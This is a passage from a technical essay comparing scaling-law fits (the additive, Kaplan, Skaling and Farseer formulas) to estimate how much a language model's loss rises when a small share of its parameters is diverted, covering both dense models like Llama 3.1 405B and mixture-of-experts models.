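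These factors correspond to small differences in nats, because the curves are nearly flat at that scale. In a compute-optimal model, the loss falls by S_N per unit of ln C. If S_N is about 0.015 nats, a factor of 14 corresponds to 0.04 nats and a factor of 146 to 0.07. Still, 0.04 nats is nearly the whole parameter term for Llama 3.1 405B. The fits could differ in E or in the data term instead, but the quality of the fit doesn't rule out a disagreement about the parameter term. Some of the spread also comes from poor optimisation. With a grid of starting points close to the one in the 2022 study, the fitting penalty was between 2% and 180% above its minimum. Llama 3.1 405B is also outside the range of the comparison, with at least 750 times the compute of any DeepMind run.

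### Miscounted parameters

A fit also depends on the values of N. If every count is wrong by the same factor, A changes to compensate and S_N stays the same, as long as the new model's parameters are counted in the same way. Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on the DeepMind runs by multiplying the counts by factors from a thousandth to a thousand. The exponent α stayed almost constant except at the two smallest factors, where the fits broke down. They also refitted the formula with each of three plausible ways of counting the DeepMind models' parameters, and none of the five constants changed significantly.

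An error that adds the same number to every parameter count has a different effect, because it changes small counts by a larger proportion than large ones. By the standard formula, the smallest DeepMind model has 42 million parameters and the largest about 15 billion. Adding 40 million to each nearly doubles the smallest count but increases the largest by only 0.3%, so the largest model appears to be 183 times the size of the smallest instead of 356 times. The loss still falls by the same amount, but over a smaller apparent range of sizes, so the fitted exponent α is larger. When Schaeffer and colleagues varied the added constant from minus 40 million to plus 40 million, α rose from 0.199 to 0.481.

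The differences in α between these fits matter a great deal at 405 billion parameters, because S_N is proportional to N^(−α). The Epoch constants imply that S_N is 0.124 nats at a billion parameters. If all these fits agreed on that value, S_N at 405 billion would be 0.038 nats with the lowest α and 0.007 nats with the highest.

Leaving out the embedding parameters is roughly this type of error. Embeddings make up more than a third of all parameters in the smallest DeepMind model and about 1% in the largest. From the DeepMind configurations, Pearce and Song estimated that a model with n other parameters has 47,491 × n^(1/3) embedding parameters. For n = 405 billion, this is less than a thousandth of the total. Counting the new model's embeddings therefore makes almost no difference, but counting them in the small models used for the fit makes a large difference. According to Schaeffer and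 colleagues, α rose from 0.135 to 0.366 when Pearce and Song included them.

### Fits to other models and other text

Volkova and colleagues trained models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters with five optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a network's parameters during training. AdamW is the standard one, and Muon, Scion, Shampoo and SOAP are newer alternatives. They fitted the additive form separately for each optimiser. The fits described the data closely, but the constants varied widely, with A ranging from 449 to 4,966. For AdamW, the standard error of A was almost as large as A itself.

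*Time Matters* (Inbar and Sernau, 2024) kept the 2022 paper's exponents and refitted only A, B and E, using 767 models of 319,000 to 310 million parameters. Each model trained for three hours on C4, a large collection of web text, so faster models saw more tokens. The refit gave A = 195.76, about half the original value. Because α is unchanged, S_N is also about half its original value at every size. The losses are not directly comparable with DeepMind's, because these models used a vocabulary of only 8,000 tokens. Each token therefore covers less text on average, so the same rise in loss per character is fewer nats per token.

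The highest estimates come from Sardana and colleagues, who fitted the formula to runs with up to 100, 250 and 500 tokens per parameter and then to all their runs. Their exponents for N are between 0.08 and 0.18, far below the 2022 paper's 0.34. A lower exponent means that S_N declines more slowly with size.

| Fit | α | E | S_N at 1 billion parameters | S_N at 405 billion parameters | S_N/S_D for Llama 3.1 405B |
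|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original constants | 0.339 | 1.69 | 0.122 | 0.016 | 0.8 |
| Epoch constants | 0.348 | 1.82 | 0.124 | 0.015 | 1.4 |
| Epoch, all 245 runs | 0.345 | 1.89 | 0.126 | 0.016 | 2.6 |
| Volkova and colleagues, AdamW | 0.49 | 2.11 | 0.095 | 0.005 | 1.3 |
| Same study, Muon | 0.40 | 1.90 | 0.115 | 0.010 | 1.3 |
| Same study, Scion | 0.34 | 1.80 | 0.133 | 0.017 | 1.8 |
| Same study, Shampoo | 0.46 | 2.00 | 0.119 | 0.008 | 1.1 |
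| Same study, SOAP | 0.44 | 2.00 | 0.105 | 0.007 | 1.0 |
| Inbar and Sernau | 0.34 | 2.34 | 0.058 | 0.008 | 0.7 |
| Sardana and colleagues, up to 100 tokens per parameter | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.110 | 0.068 | 1.0 |
| Same study, up to 250 | 0.13 | 0.98 | 0.125 | 0.057 | 1.2 |
| Same study, up to 500 | 0.13 | 0.95 | 0.150 | 0.069 | 1.5 |
| Same study, all runs | 0.18 | 1.45 | 0.145 | 0.049 | 2.2 |

(S_N in nats per token. Where the exponents have only two decimals, rounding alone could change S_N at 405 billion by about 10%.)

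At a billion parameters, S_N is between 0.095 and 0.150 nats in all the fits except Inbar and Sernau's, despite differences in text, tokenizer and architecture. Most of these studies trained models of about that size, so their data constrain the slope there. At 405 billion parameters, the estimates differ by a factor of 14. Diverting 1% of the parameters would raise the loss by 0.00005 nats according to the AdamW fit and by 0.0007 nats according to Sardana and colleagues' fit to runs of up to 500 tokens per parameter.

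The extrapolated values depend heavily on E. The higher E is, the more of a large model's loss the fit attributes to the unpredictability of text, and the less it leaves for extra parameters to remove. Sardana and colleagues' fit to their shorter runs has E = 0.17, which would mean an ideal reader could give the right token a probability of 84% on average (as a geometric mean). That is hard to believe, and E rose to 1.45 when they included all their runs. The DeepMind experiments are a better guide to very large models because they went up to 16 billion parameters, compared with 6 billion for Sardana and colleagues and 1.5 billion for Volkova and colleagues. Even so, the value of 0.015 or 0.016 could plausibly be wrong by a factor of three in either direction.

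The ratio S_N/S_D varies much less across the fits in the table, from 0.7 to 2.6, because a fit with a high E has a smaller data term as well as a smaller parameter term. Making up for the loss of 1% of Llama 3.1 405B's parameters would therefore take 0.7% to 2.6% more training tokens. The estimate in tokens is better established than the estimate in nats, although the original and Epoch constants alone would suggest the opposite.

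### Runs at a single ratio of tokens to parameters

Developers often train all their test models at the same number of tokens per parameter, usually 20. Then N and D always rise together, and the fit can't tell which of them lowered the loss. If D = kN in every run, the additive form becomes

L = E + A/N^α + Bk^(−β)/N^β

The two power laws now depend on the same variable. If α and β are equal, they merge into a single term, (A + Bk^(−α))/N^α, and only the sum in the numerator affects the loss. For example, with k = 20 and both exponents at 0.35, raising A by 100 and lowering B by 285 would not change any prediction for these runs. S_N is proportional to A, so it could be anything from zero up to the value it would have if parameters accounted for all the reducible loss.

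Real exponents are close but not exactly equal. In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) measured the problem by the condition number, which is large when small errors in the data produce large errors in the constants. They proved that it grows with the inverse square of the gap between the exponents. The gap is 0.054 in the original constants and 0.018 in the Epoch constants, so if the Epoch constants are right, the condition number is about nine times as large as the original ones imply. For a single ratio of tokens to parameters and a typical set of model sizes, they calculated that the confidence interval for A would be about ten thousand times as wide as the one for the combined coefficient.

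A formula can closely fit the runs used to estimate it and still predict other runs much less well. Kricheli and colleagues trained models of 5 to 77 million parameters using two designs. One used twelve ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter, and the other combined ten model sizes with twelve amounts of data in a grid. The fits to the narrow range of ratios explained 98.5% of the variance in the runs they were fitted to, but only 83.7% in runs held back for testing. The grid fits explained 95.3% and 93.2%. On Wikipedia text, the narrow-range fit implied that the best model size grows with training compute C as C^0.36, and the grid fit implied C^0.68.

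How far this carries over to larger models is unclear. When Kricheli and colleagues compared subsets of equal size from ten public collections of training runs, the grid-like subset predicted better in only half the pairs. They also derived a test of whether the planned ratios are spread widely enough, which a developer can apply before training. Of 24 published designs, 11 passed and 13 failed, most of them by a small margin. The DeepMind runs, with ratios from 0.04 to 341, passed comfortably, so the Epoch value of S_N is not affected by too narrow a spread. Volkova and colleagues' runs, with ratios from 30 to 200, failed, which may explain some of the scatter in their constants. A wide spread of ratios separates A from B, but extrapolating to 405 billion parameters still requires runs with large models.

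Runs at a single ratio of tokens to parameters still determine the sum S_N + S_D, because ln N and ln D rise by equal amounts and the slope of the loss is that sum. If the ratio is compute-optimal, the two sensitivities are equal and S_N is half the measured slope. This estimate is not very sensitive to the choice of ratio. If S_N/S_D were 1.35, as the Epoch constants imply for Llama 3.1 405B, half the slope would underestimate S_N by about 13%.

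## How much does the estimate move when the formula itself changes?

All the fits compared so far use the additive form, in which S_N cannot depend on the number of training tokens. Coupled forms drop this restriction. When researchers fit both forms to the same runs, the values of S_N are fairly close at the model sizes they trained but further apart at 405 billion parameters. The coupled value is 1.6 times the additive value in one large collection of runs and 3 times in another, and some formulas with no irreducible loss give even higher values.

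### Kaplan and colleagues' joint law

The oldest coupled form is the joint law that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020:

L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^(α_D)

Their fit gave α_N = 0.076, α_D = 0.103, N_c = 6.4 × 10^13 and D_c = 1.8 × 10^13. Let w_N and w_D be the shares that the first and second terms contribute to the sum in the square brackets, so that they add up to 1. The chain rule then gives

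S_N = α_N × w_N × L

S_D = α_D × w_D × L

For Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, the first term is 41.9 and the second is 1.15, so w_N is 0.97. The predicted loss is 1.47 nats, and S_N is 0.109 nats, about seven times the value from the DeepMind runs.

S_N is so high because the law has no floor. When data is plentiful, w_N is close to 1 and S_N is 7.6% of the total loss, however large the model. In a formula with a floor, S_N is a share of only the reducible loss, which shrinks as models grow. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* found that leaving out the floor can also make the exponents in one-variable fits too low by more than a factor of two.

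The ratio S_N/S_D comes to 27, but it doesn't measure the same thing as the exchange rate between parameters and tokens that we calculated for the additive form. Kaplan and colleagues fitted the joint law to models trained on a limited data set until the test loss stopped improving. The term D_c/D therefore describes overfitting to a small data set, not the increase in loss from a shorter training run on fresh text.

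### Slopes measured without a scaling law

One can also estimate the slope directly from the runs, as Videau and colleagues did for 404 runs from the public Farseer collection, with models of up to 6.4 billion parameters trained on up to 512 billion tokens. Around each run, they fitted a small polynomial in ln N and ln D to the nearest runs, weighting the closest most heavily. The polynomial's linear coefficients are the local slopes, and the coefficient of the product term measures how N and D interact.

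The benefit of one more parameter, −∂L/∂N, fell roughly as N^(−1.3) and rose roughly as D^0.13. S_N is N times this quantity, so it varies as N^(−0.3) × D^0.13. Doubling the parameters lowers S_N by about 19%, close to the 21% from the DeepMind constants. Doubling the tokens raises S_N by about 9%, whereas in the additive form S_N does not depend on the number of tokens.

The more direct test is the mixed derivative, ∂²L/∂N∂D, which is how much the slope with respect to parameters changes as data is added. It is exactly zero in any formula that adds a function of N to a function of D. Videau and colleagues found that it was nonzero everywhere on the grid and mostly negative. A negative value means that adding a parameter lowers the loss more when the model sees more data. This makes sense, because a model trained on too little text can't make full use of extra capacity.

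Estimates of this kind call for caution because they are sensitive to noise in the runs and to how many neighbours one includes. The interaction may also partly reflect the training settings, since a badly chosen learning rate at some sizes would distort the loss surface. Videau and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason why different collections show different amounts of coupling.

*On the origin of neural scaling laws* goes further and recommends giving up two-variable formulas. It fits a separate curve for each amount of data,

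L = E_D + A_D/N^(α_D)

where all three constants can change with D. The slope at that D is then S_N = α_D × A_D/N^(α_D). To fill the gaps between the runs, the study trains a small neural network to predict the loss from N and D, and this gives clearly lower errors on held-out runs than the additive form. Methods like these are useful within the range of the data. But a separate curve for 15.6 trillion tokens would require runs of that length, and a flexible regression has nothing to guide it at 405 billion parameters. To extrapolate that far, one has to choose a formula.

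### The Skaling law

Videau and colleagues propose adding one constant to the additive form, an exponent k on the sum of its two reducible terms:

L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

They call it the Skaling law. When k = 1, it is the additive form. With any other k, N and D interact, as they do in Kaplan and colleagues' law, but the formula still has a loss floor and separate exponents for parameters and data.

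If w_N and w_D now stand for the shares of the two terms inside the brackets, the sensitivities are

S_N = kα × w_N × (L − E)

S_D = kβ × w_D × (L − E)

When k is below 1, more data raises S_N because the increase in the share w_N more than offsets the fall in the reducible loss L − E.

Dividing one sensitivity by the other removes k:

S_N/S_D = (αA/N^α)/(βB/D^β)

This is the same expression as in the additive form, so the rule for the compute-optimal model doesn't change. The ratio's value still differs, because refitting with a free k changes A, B, α and β.

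Videau and colleagues fitted the law to the Farseer runs and to their own SK-Grid collection, whose models have 134 million to 4.9 billion parameters and were trained on 316 million to 316 billion tokens. The fitted k was between 0.31 and 0.45. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* fitted the same law to models of six sizes, from 47 million to 1.7 billion parameters, trained on up to 300 billion tokens of web text, and found k = 0.41 with a standard error of 0.03, far from the additive value of 1.

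In the coupled form, S_N depends on the amount of training data. With the SK-Grid constants, it is 0.012 nats for a 405-billion-parameter model trained on one trillion tokens and 0.031 nats for the same model trained on 15.6 trillion. The additive fit to the same runs gives 0.019 nats in both cases. Under the coupled form, diverting 1% of the parameters therefore raises the loss by 0.00012 nats after the shorter training run and 0.00031 nats after the longer one.

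The difference is also large for small models trained on very many tokens. For a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, roughly the smallest Llama 3 model, the additive fit to SK-Grid gives S_N = 0.073 nats and the Skaling fit gives 0.147. So in the coupled form, over-training raises the value of parameters in nats as well as in tokens.

### The Farseer law

The Farseer runs come from Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, who trained about a thousand models and fitted a more flexible formula, also called Farseer. It keeps a power law in D but lets both its coefficient and its exponent depend on N:

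L(N, D) = U(N) + b(N)/D^(a(N))

U(N) = exp(−0.021 N^0.169 − 0.091)

b(N) = exp(88.01 N^(−0.1) − 6.287)

a(N) = exp(−0.124 N^0.123 + 0.424)

They fitted it in stages. For each model size, they subtracted the loss at √2·D tokens from the loss at D tokens, which cancels anything that depends only on N. The difference fell as a power of D, which gave a coefficient and an exponent for that size. They then found smooth curves through these values. Finally, they subtracted the fitted data term from each loss and averaged the remainders at each size to get U(N).

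The Farseer paper chose the shape of U(N) by trying several simple functions. An exponential of a power of N fitted the remainders with about one-eighth the squared error of a power law. But this function goes to zero as N grows, so the Farseer law has no irreducible loss. The choice was based on fit to models of 0.2 to 6.4 billion parameters, a range in which irreducible loss is hard to detect.

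Writing V for the data term b(N)/D^(a(N)), the sensitivities are

S_D = a(N) × V

S_N = 0.00355 N^0.169 × U(N) + V × [8.80 N^(−0.1) − 0.0153 N^0.123 × a(N) × ln D]

For Llama 3.1 405B, the first part of S_N is 0.043 and the second is −0.012, which gives S_N = 0.032. S_D is 0.0084, so the ratio of S_N to S_D is 3.8.

These values are rough, because Li and colleagues print only one to four significant figures of each constant. The printed constants also do not reproduce the paper's conclusion that the best number of tokens per parameter rises steadily with compute, in line with models such as Llama 3.1. At a budget of 10^23 operations, S_N calculated from these constants is larger than S_D at both 5 and 100 tokens per parameter, which would favour a larger model and less data in either case.

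Outside the trained range, the printed formula also reverses the effect of data. At 5 billion parameters, S_N rises when the model is trained on more tokens, as in the Skaling law, but at 405 billion parameters it falls from 0.051 at 100 billion tokens to 0.032 at 15.6 trillion.

Differences in units also make the losses hard to compare. Li and colleagues measure loss per character and call it bits per character, but they don't give the base of the logarithm. For 5 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, their formula gives a loss of 0.45, while the fits by Videau and colleagues to the Farseer runs give about 0.8. The two papers must be using different loss measurements. We can compare the additive and Skaling values for these runs with each other, because both come from one paper, but not directly with values from the Farseer law or values in nats per token. The ratios S_N/L and S_N/S_D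 don't depend on the unit, because changing it multiplies every loss and slope by the same factor.

### Comparing the formulas on the same runs

The table gives S_N at two points. The first is a model with 5 billion parameters (3 billion for the runs on computer code, described below) trained on 100 billion tokens, which is within or close to the range of the larger collections. The second is Llama 3.1 405B.

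| Runs and formula | Floor, E | S_N at 5 billion parameters | S_N at 405 billion | S_N/L at 405 billion | S_N/S_D at 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, additive (Epoch constants) | 1.82 | 0.071 | 0.015 | 0.8% | 1.4 |
| SK-Grid, additive | 1.75 | 0.086 | 0.019 | 1.0% | 1.1 |
| SK-Grid, Skaling | 1.14 | 0.084 | 0.031 | 2.0% | 0.6 |
| Farseer runs, additive | 0.45 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 1.7% | 0.5 |
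| Farseer runs, Skaling | 0.03 | 0.043 | 0.029 | 6.9% | 1.1 |
| Farseer runs, Farseer law | 0 | 0.023 | 0.032 | 11% | 3.8 |
| OpenEuroLLM, additive (unreliable) | 1.42 | 0.111 | 0.032 | 1.8% | 0.5 |
| OpenEuroLLM, Skaling | 1.03 | 0.079 | 0.028 | 1.9% | 0.6 |
| Code, additive | 0.22 | 0.0065 | 0.0006 | 0.3% | 0.2 |
| Code, Farseer law | 0 | 0.0075 | 0.046 | 40% | 27 |
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0 | 0.136 | 0.109 | 7.4% | 27 |

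(Floors and S_N are in nats per token, except for the Farseer and code runs, which use their own units.)

On SK-Grid, the additive and Skaling values differ by only 2% at 5 billion parameters, but the Skaling value is 60% higher at 405 billion. On the Farseer runs, the Skaling value is about 40% higher at 5 billion and three times the additive value at 405 billion.

The SK-Grid values are probably the most relevant to Llama 3.1 405B, because Videau and colleagues used Llama 3's tokenizer and 40% of their text was code or mathematics, which is close to Meta's mixture. The Skaling fit implies that diverting 1% of the parameters raises the loss by 0.0003 nats, about twice the estimate from the DeepMind constants. The Skaling fit to the OpenEuroLLM runs gives almost the same result with a different tokenizer and different text.

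The constants behind the additive row for OpenEuroLLM can't be right, so the row doesn't reliably contradict this pattern, even though its S_N is higher than the coupled one. For a model with a billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, well inside the experiment's range, these constants predict a loss of 2.90 nats, while the Skaling constants predict 2.23. Two fits that both follow the runs closely can't disagree by two thirds of a nat. The discrepancy probably arises because the published constants are averages over bootstrap refits. Many pairs of A and α fit well, but their average may not, and the standard errors of A and B in this fit are at least as large as the constants themselves.

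Rounding affects the other rows too, since Videau and colleagues give their exponents to only two decimal places. The resulting error of 10% or 20% in S_N is small compared with a factor of three, but it makes the 60% difference on SK-Grid less certain than it looks.

Most of the ratios S_N/S_D lie between 0.5 and 1.4, so making up for diverting 1% of the parameters would take about 0.5% to 1.4% more tokens. The ratios from the Farseer law, Kaplan and colleagues' law and the fits to code fall outside this range.

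Fitted to the Farseer runs, the additive form gives a ratio of 0.5 for Llama 3.1 405B, while the Skaling law gives 1.1. The ratios differ because the two formulas imply different amounts of training data for a large model. Videau and colleagues located the optimum from the measured slopes with two methods of smoothing the runs, and with both, the optimal number of tokens per parameter fell as compute grew. Extrapolated to 2 × 10^25 operations, the measured trends and the Skaling law give 20 to 40 tokens per parameter, while the additive fit gives about 380. Meta's own experiments put the optimum for a slightly larger budget at about 41, which is much closer to the Skaling law's estimate.

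The fall contradicts the trend that Li and colleagues report from the same collection, so it is unclear whether the best ratio rises or falls with compute. The direction may also differ between models. On SK-Grid, the Skaling constants imply that the ratio rises.

### Why a lower floor makes parameters worth more

As with the refits of the additive form, the values at 405 billion parameters differ mainly because the floors differ.

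On SK-Grid, both formulas predict a loss of 2.2 to 2.3 nats for a 5-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. The additive fit has a floor of 1.75 nats, which leaves 0.53 nats of reducible loss. The Skaling fit has a floor of 1.14 nats, which leaves 1.08 nats, about twice as much.

S_N is nevertheless almost the same, because the larger reducible loss falls more slowly. In either formula S_N is the product of three numbers, which are the exponent kα, the share of the bracketed sum that comes from parameters, and the reducible loss. With k = 1 for the additive form, the products are

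additive: 0.34 × 0.477 × 0.528 = 0.086

Skaling: 0.226 × 0.346 × 1.078 = 0.084

The runs constrain the products much more than the separate factors, because the products are the slopes of the surface that researchers measured. Over a limited range of sizes, a high floor with a fast decay looks like a low floor with a slow decay.

Outside that range, the two fits diverge. At 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, the additive fit leaves 0.11 nats of reducible loss while the Skaling fit leaves 0.40, which is why the Skaling fit gives a higher S_N.

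The same thing happens more strongly on the Farseer runs, where the floor drops from 0.45 to 0.03. Videau and colleagues don't take this to mean text is almost perfectly predictable. None of their runs is large enough for the loss to level off, so the data determine the total loss but not how it divides between a constant and a slowly decaying term. With k below 1, the slowly decaying term can fit curvature that the additive form can fit only with a higher floor.

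We have a reason to distrust the highest values in the table. The entropy of text is above zero, so a formula with no floor must overestimate how much loss is left to remove beyond some size. We can't tell from this argument what that size is, or whether the additive floors are right, since they are fitted constants too.

The coupled form also seems to extrapolate more steadily, even if its floor is uncertain. Videau and colleagues refitted both formulas without most of the high-compute runs, keeping only the smallest models, trained on every amount of data, and the shortest runs, with models of every size. At 405 billion parameters, refitting lowered the additive estimate of S_N from 0.019 to 0.005 nats on SK-Grid and from 0.010 to 0.003 on the Farseer runs. The Skaling estimates fell only from 0.031 to 0.024 and from 0.029 to 0.022. An additive estimate therefore depends heavily on the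 choice of runs, probably because a formula without an interaction has to trade off its fit to small models with plentiful data against its fit to large models with little.

### Fits to computer code

The largest disagreement comes from *Scaling Laws for Code*, in which Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained 117 models of 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters on 2 to 128 billion tokens of code from public software repositories. They fitted both the additive form and the Farseer law to all 117 runs. The average error was 1.03% for the additive form and 0.82% for the Farseer law.

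At 3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the two fits give similar values of S_N, 0.0065 and 0.0075. At Llama 3.1 405B's size and training length, the additive fit's value falls to 0.0006, while the Farseer fit's value rises to 0.046, which is 76 times the additive value.

The additive fit has a floor of 0.219, and its parameter term falls quickly, with an exponent of 0.49. Under this fit, adding parameters to a 405-billion-parameter model would barely lower its loss. The Farseer fit has no floor and predicts a loss of 0.114 for the same model, about half the additive fit's floor. Under the Farseer fit, S_N would be 40% of the total loss.

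The Farseer law has a zero floor built in, so the fit is not evidence for Luo and colleagues' suggestion that performance on code may have no theoretical ceiling. Videau and colleagues fitted what appears to be the same collection of 117 code runs, with losses on a different scale. The Skaling law's floor is a free parameter, and its fitted value was 0.60, compared with 0.65 for the additive form. The fitted k was 0.77, much closer to the additive value than on ordinary text. A coupled formula can therefore describe these runs with almost as high a floor as the additive one, so the 76-fold gap mostly reflects the shape of the Farseer law.

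Three larger runs tested the code fits beyond the original range. They all used the same compute, with different combinations of model size and data:

| Parameters | Tokens | Measured loss | Additive prediction | Farseer prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.37 billion | 127 billion | 0.2568 | 0.2657 | 0.2593 |
| 2.27 billion | 341 billion | 0.2538 | 0.2623 | 0.2535 |
| 1.34 billion | 567 billion | 0.2585 | 0.2629 | 0.2558 |

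The Farseer law was closer each time, with errors of 0.1% to 1.0%, compared with 1.7% to 3.5% for the additive form. These results support the law as a description of models up to about 6 billion parameters, but they are little evidence for a prediction about a model more than sixty times that size.

### Which formula predicts larger runs better?

Coupled forms have usually predicted the losses of runs held out for testing more accurately than the additive form. On SK-Grid, Videau and colleagues held out three runs of 5.8 to 10.8 billion parameters. The additive form's predictions were off by 5.2% on average, and the Skaling law's by 0.7%. In the OpenEuroLLM study, the typical error on a held-out model with 1.7 billion parameters was 0.0174 nats for the additive form and 0.0056 nats for the Skaling law.

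Videau and colleagues also grouped the Farseer runs by tokens per parameter and held out the eight runs that used the most compute in each of 14 groups. The average error on these runs was 2.3% for the additive form and 0.6% for the Skaling law. The additive form's error was largest, at 3.5%, between 10 and 40 tokens per parameter, a range that includes Llama 3.1 405B's ratio of 38.5.

The direction of the errors matters more for S_N than their size. All three additive predictions for the larger code models were too high. The same must be true for most of the largest SK-Grid runs, where the Skaling predictions were the accurate ones. At 10.8 billion parameters and 154 billion tokens, the additive constants predict about 2.19 nats and the Skaling constants about 2.10. If the loss of larger models stays below the additive curve, the curve underestimates how much scale still helps. That favours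 a higher S_N, a higher S_D or both, but it doesn't show which, because the larger runs usually had more tokens as well as more parameters.

However, the evidence for coupling is weaker in the largest models. The Farseer collection includes seven test runs of 2.3 to 25 billion parameters, beyond the fitted range in both size and data. The additive form missed them by 2.46% and the Skaling law by 2.31%. Videau and colleagues then refitted both formulas to differences in loss between pairs of runs, which removes the loss floor E from the fit, and recovered E afterwards as a median. The additive error on the seven runs fell to 0.79%, while the Skaling error fell only to 1.55%. So at least some of the additive form's error comes from a badly estimated floor rather than a missing interaction. On SK-Grid, however, the same correction left the additive form with an error of 3.7%, against 0.4% for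 the Skaling law.

The Farseer law's reported error depends on who fits it. Li and colleagues report an error of 0.47% for their 25-billion-parameter model and an average of 0.50% over six test points, compared with 2.68% for the additive form. Videau and colleagues fitted the law themselves and got an average error of 2.43% on the seven largest runs, which varied widely with the choice of training runs. Using the original fitting procedure did not significantly improve their results. Li and colleagues had warned that ordinary regression gives errors about ten times as large as their staged method does, so the difficulty of fitting nine constants may explain part of the difference.

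The coupling is also weak in the DeepMind runs, which produced the baseline estimate of 0.015 or 0.016 nats. When Videau and colleagues fitted the Skaling law to 245 of these runs, k was 0.77 with a standard deviation of 0.06, and the floor fell only from 1.91 to 1.85 nats. The Skaling law predicted longer runs slightly better than the additive form and larger models slightly worse. These runs give no strong reason to abandon the additive form. However, the Epoch constants leave only 0.075 nats of reducible loss for Llama 3.1 405B, so a floor 0.06 nats lower could raise S_N considerably if most of the difference went to the parameter term.

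No test in these studies reaches the scale of Llama 3.1 405B. The largest model tested has 25 billion parameters, a sixteenth as many. Among tested models with more than 2 billion parameters, the longest training run used about 450 billion tokens, 1/34 of the amount used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

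## What counts as a parameter in a mixture-of-experts model?

The calculations so far are for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many of the largest recent models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small share of their parameters on each token. For these models, N could mean the number of parameters stored or the number used on each token. If a model stores a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion per token, putting these two counts into the dense formula gives values of S_N that differ by a factor of more than three.

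### Experts and routing

Each layer of a transformer has two main parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single feed-forward network with many separate ones, called experts. A small matrix, the router, scores every expert for the current token, and the layer runs only the K experts with the highest scores. Its output is

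y(x) = Σ p_i(x) f_i(x)

where the sum runs over the K chosen experts, f_i(x) is the output of expert i, and the weights p_i(x) come from the router and add up to 1. The choice is made afresh for each token in each layer. Some models also have a shared expert that runs on every token.

The total count, N_tot, includes every expert. The active count, N_act, includes only the experts that run on a given token, plus attention and whatever else always runs. Liew, Shinzato and Dong (2026), in *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints*, give approximate formulas for a model with l layers of width d, with n experts in each layer, k of which run on each token:

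N_tot ≈ ld²(4 + 3n/g)

N_act ≈ ld²(4 + 3k/g)

Here g is the ratio of the layer's width to an expert's internal width, and the 4 is the attention term. With 128 experts, 8 of them active, and g = 4, the brackets come to 100 for all parameters and 10 for active ones. The model uses 10% of its parameters on each token, although it runs only 6.25% of its experts.

Training takes about 6 × N_act × D operations, so extra experts take up memory but need almost no extra computation.

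### Published sizes

Some developers of open-weight models publish both total and active parameter counts. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, uses 32 billion of them (about 3%) on each token and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion (about 6%) and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters and uses 22 billion (about 9%), as its name indicates. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* that Kimi K2 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b are unusually sparse, and attribute this mainly to the wish to save on training and running costs.

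OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and architecture from its 2023 report, and developers of the leading closed models have generally kept such figures private since. We therefore use a model of Kimi K2's size as the example, with 1 trillion total parameters (N_tot), 32 billion active parameters (N_act) and 15.5 trillion training tokens (D).

With the Epoch constants, the dense formula gives S_N = 0.011 nats if N is the total parameter count and 0.037 nats if N is the active count. Diverting 1% of the parameters would therefore raise the loss by 0.00011 or 0.00037 nats, respectively. Using the total count assumes that every expert runs on every token, while using the active count leaves out the idle experts entirely.

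Neither the total nor the active parameter count alone fully predicts a mixture-of-experts model's loss. Liew and colleagues trained models of 30 million to 3 billion parameters on 9 billion tokens each. In these runs, the total count alone explained 92.6% of the variance in the logarithm of the loss, and the active count alone explained 64.1%. Models with similar totals still had clearly different losses, and the total count together with the ratio n/k explained 98.3% of the variance.

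### Two ways to divert capacity

With two counts there are two sensitivities:

S_tot = −∂L/∂(ln N_tot), with N_act held fixed

S_act = −∂L/∂(ln N_act), with N_tot held fixed

Suppose a second function takes the same fraction f of every expert and of the parts that always run. The total and active parameter counts then both fall by the fraction f, and the loss rises by about f × (S_tot + S_act).

Suppose instead that it takes over a few whole experts, which together hold a fraction f of the total parameters. If the router never sends ordinary tokens to these experts, each ordinary token still gets K experts that help prediction. The total number of parameters available for prediction falls but the active number doesn't, so the loss rises by about f × S_tot.

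A function that must influence every token would probably look more like the first case. One that matters only in rare situations could in principle look like the second, but common training methods work against this. A router may otherwise send most tokens to a few experts, so developers add a mechanism to balance the load. In the models in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (Sarkar, Tang and Zha, 2026), each expert has a bias that rises when it receives too few tokens, making the router more likely to choose it. An expert reserved for rare situations would therefore tend to receive ordinary tokens too. If the reserved experts got an equal share of the traffic and contributed nothing to prediction, they would waste about a fraction f of the active expert slots, and the penalty would be close to that in the first case.

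### Two fits of nearly the same formula

Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, extended the additive form with two terms for sparsity. Sarkar and colleagues added a variable for the size of the experts. Both laws fit the pattern

L = a/N_tot^α + b/D^β + c/r^λ + j/(r^δ N_tot^γ G^η) + e

where r is the active share. The fourth term makes the effect of sparsity depend on the model's size. G is the width of an ordinary feed-forward network divided by the width of one expert, so a higher G means smaller experts. Abnar and colleagues' law has no G, and they define r as the share of experts that run, while Sarkar and colleagues define it as N_act/N_tot.

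| Constant | Abnar and colleagues | Sarkar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| a | 16,612.5 | 8.462 |
| α | 0.5962 | 0.1048 |
| b | 5,455.67 | 88.32 |
| β | 0.3954 | 0.2070 |
| c | 0.4598 | 0.1828 |
| λ | −0.1666 | 0.1249 |
| j | 17.26 | 0.7123 |
| δ | 0.1603 | 0.5567 |
| γ | 0.1595 | 0.1702 |
| η | – | 0.9513 |
| e | 0.94 | 0.3129 |

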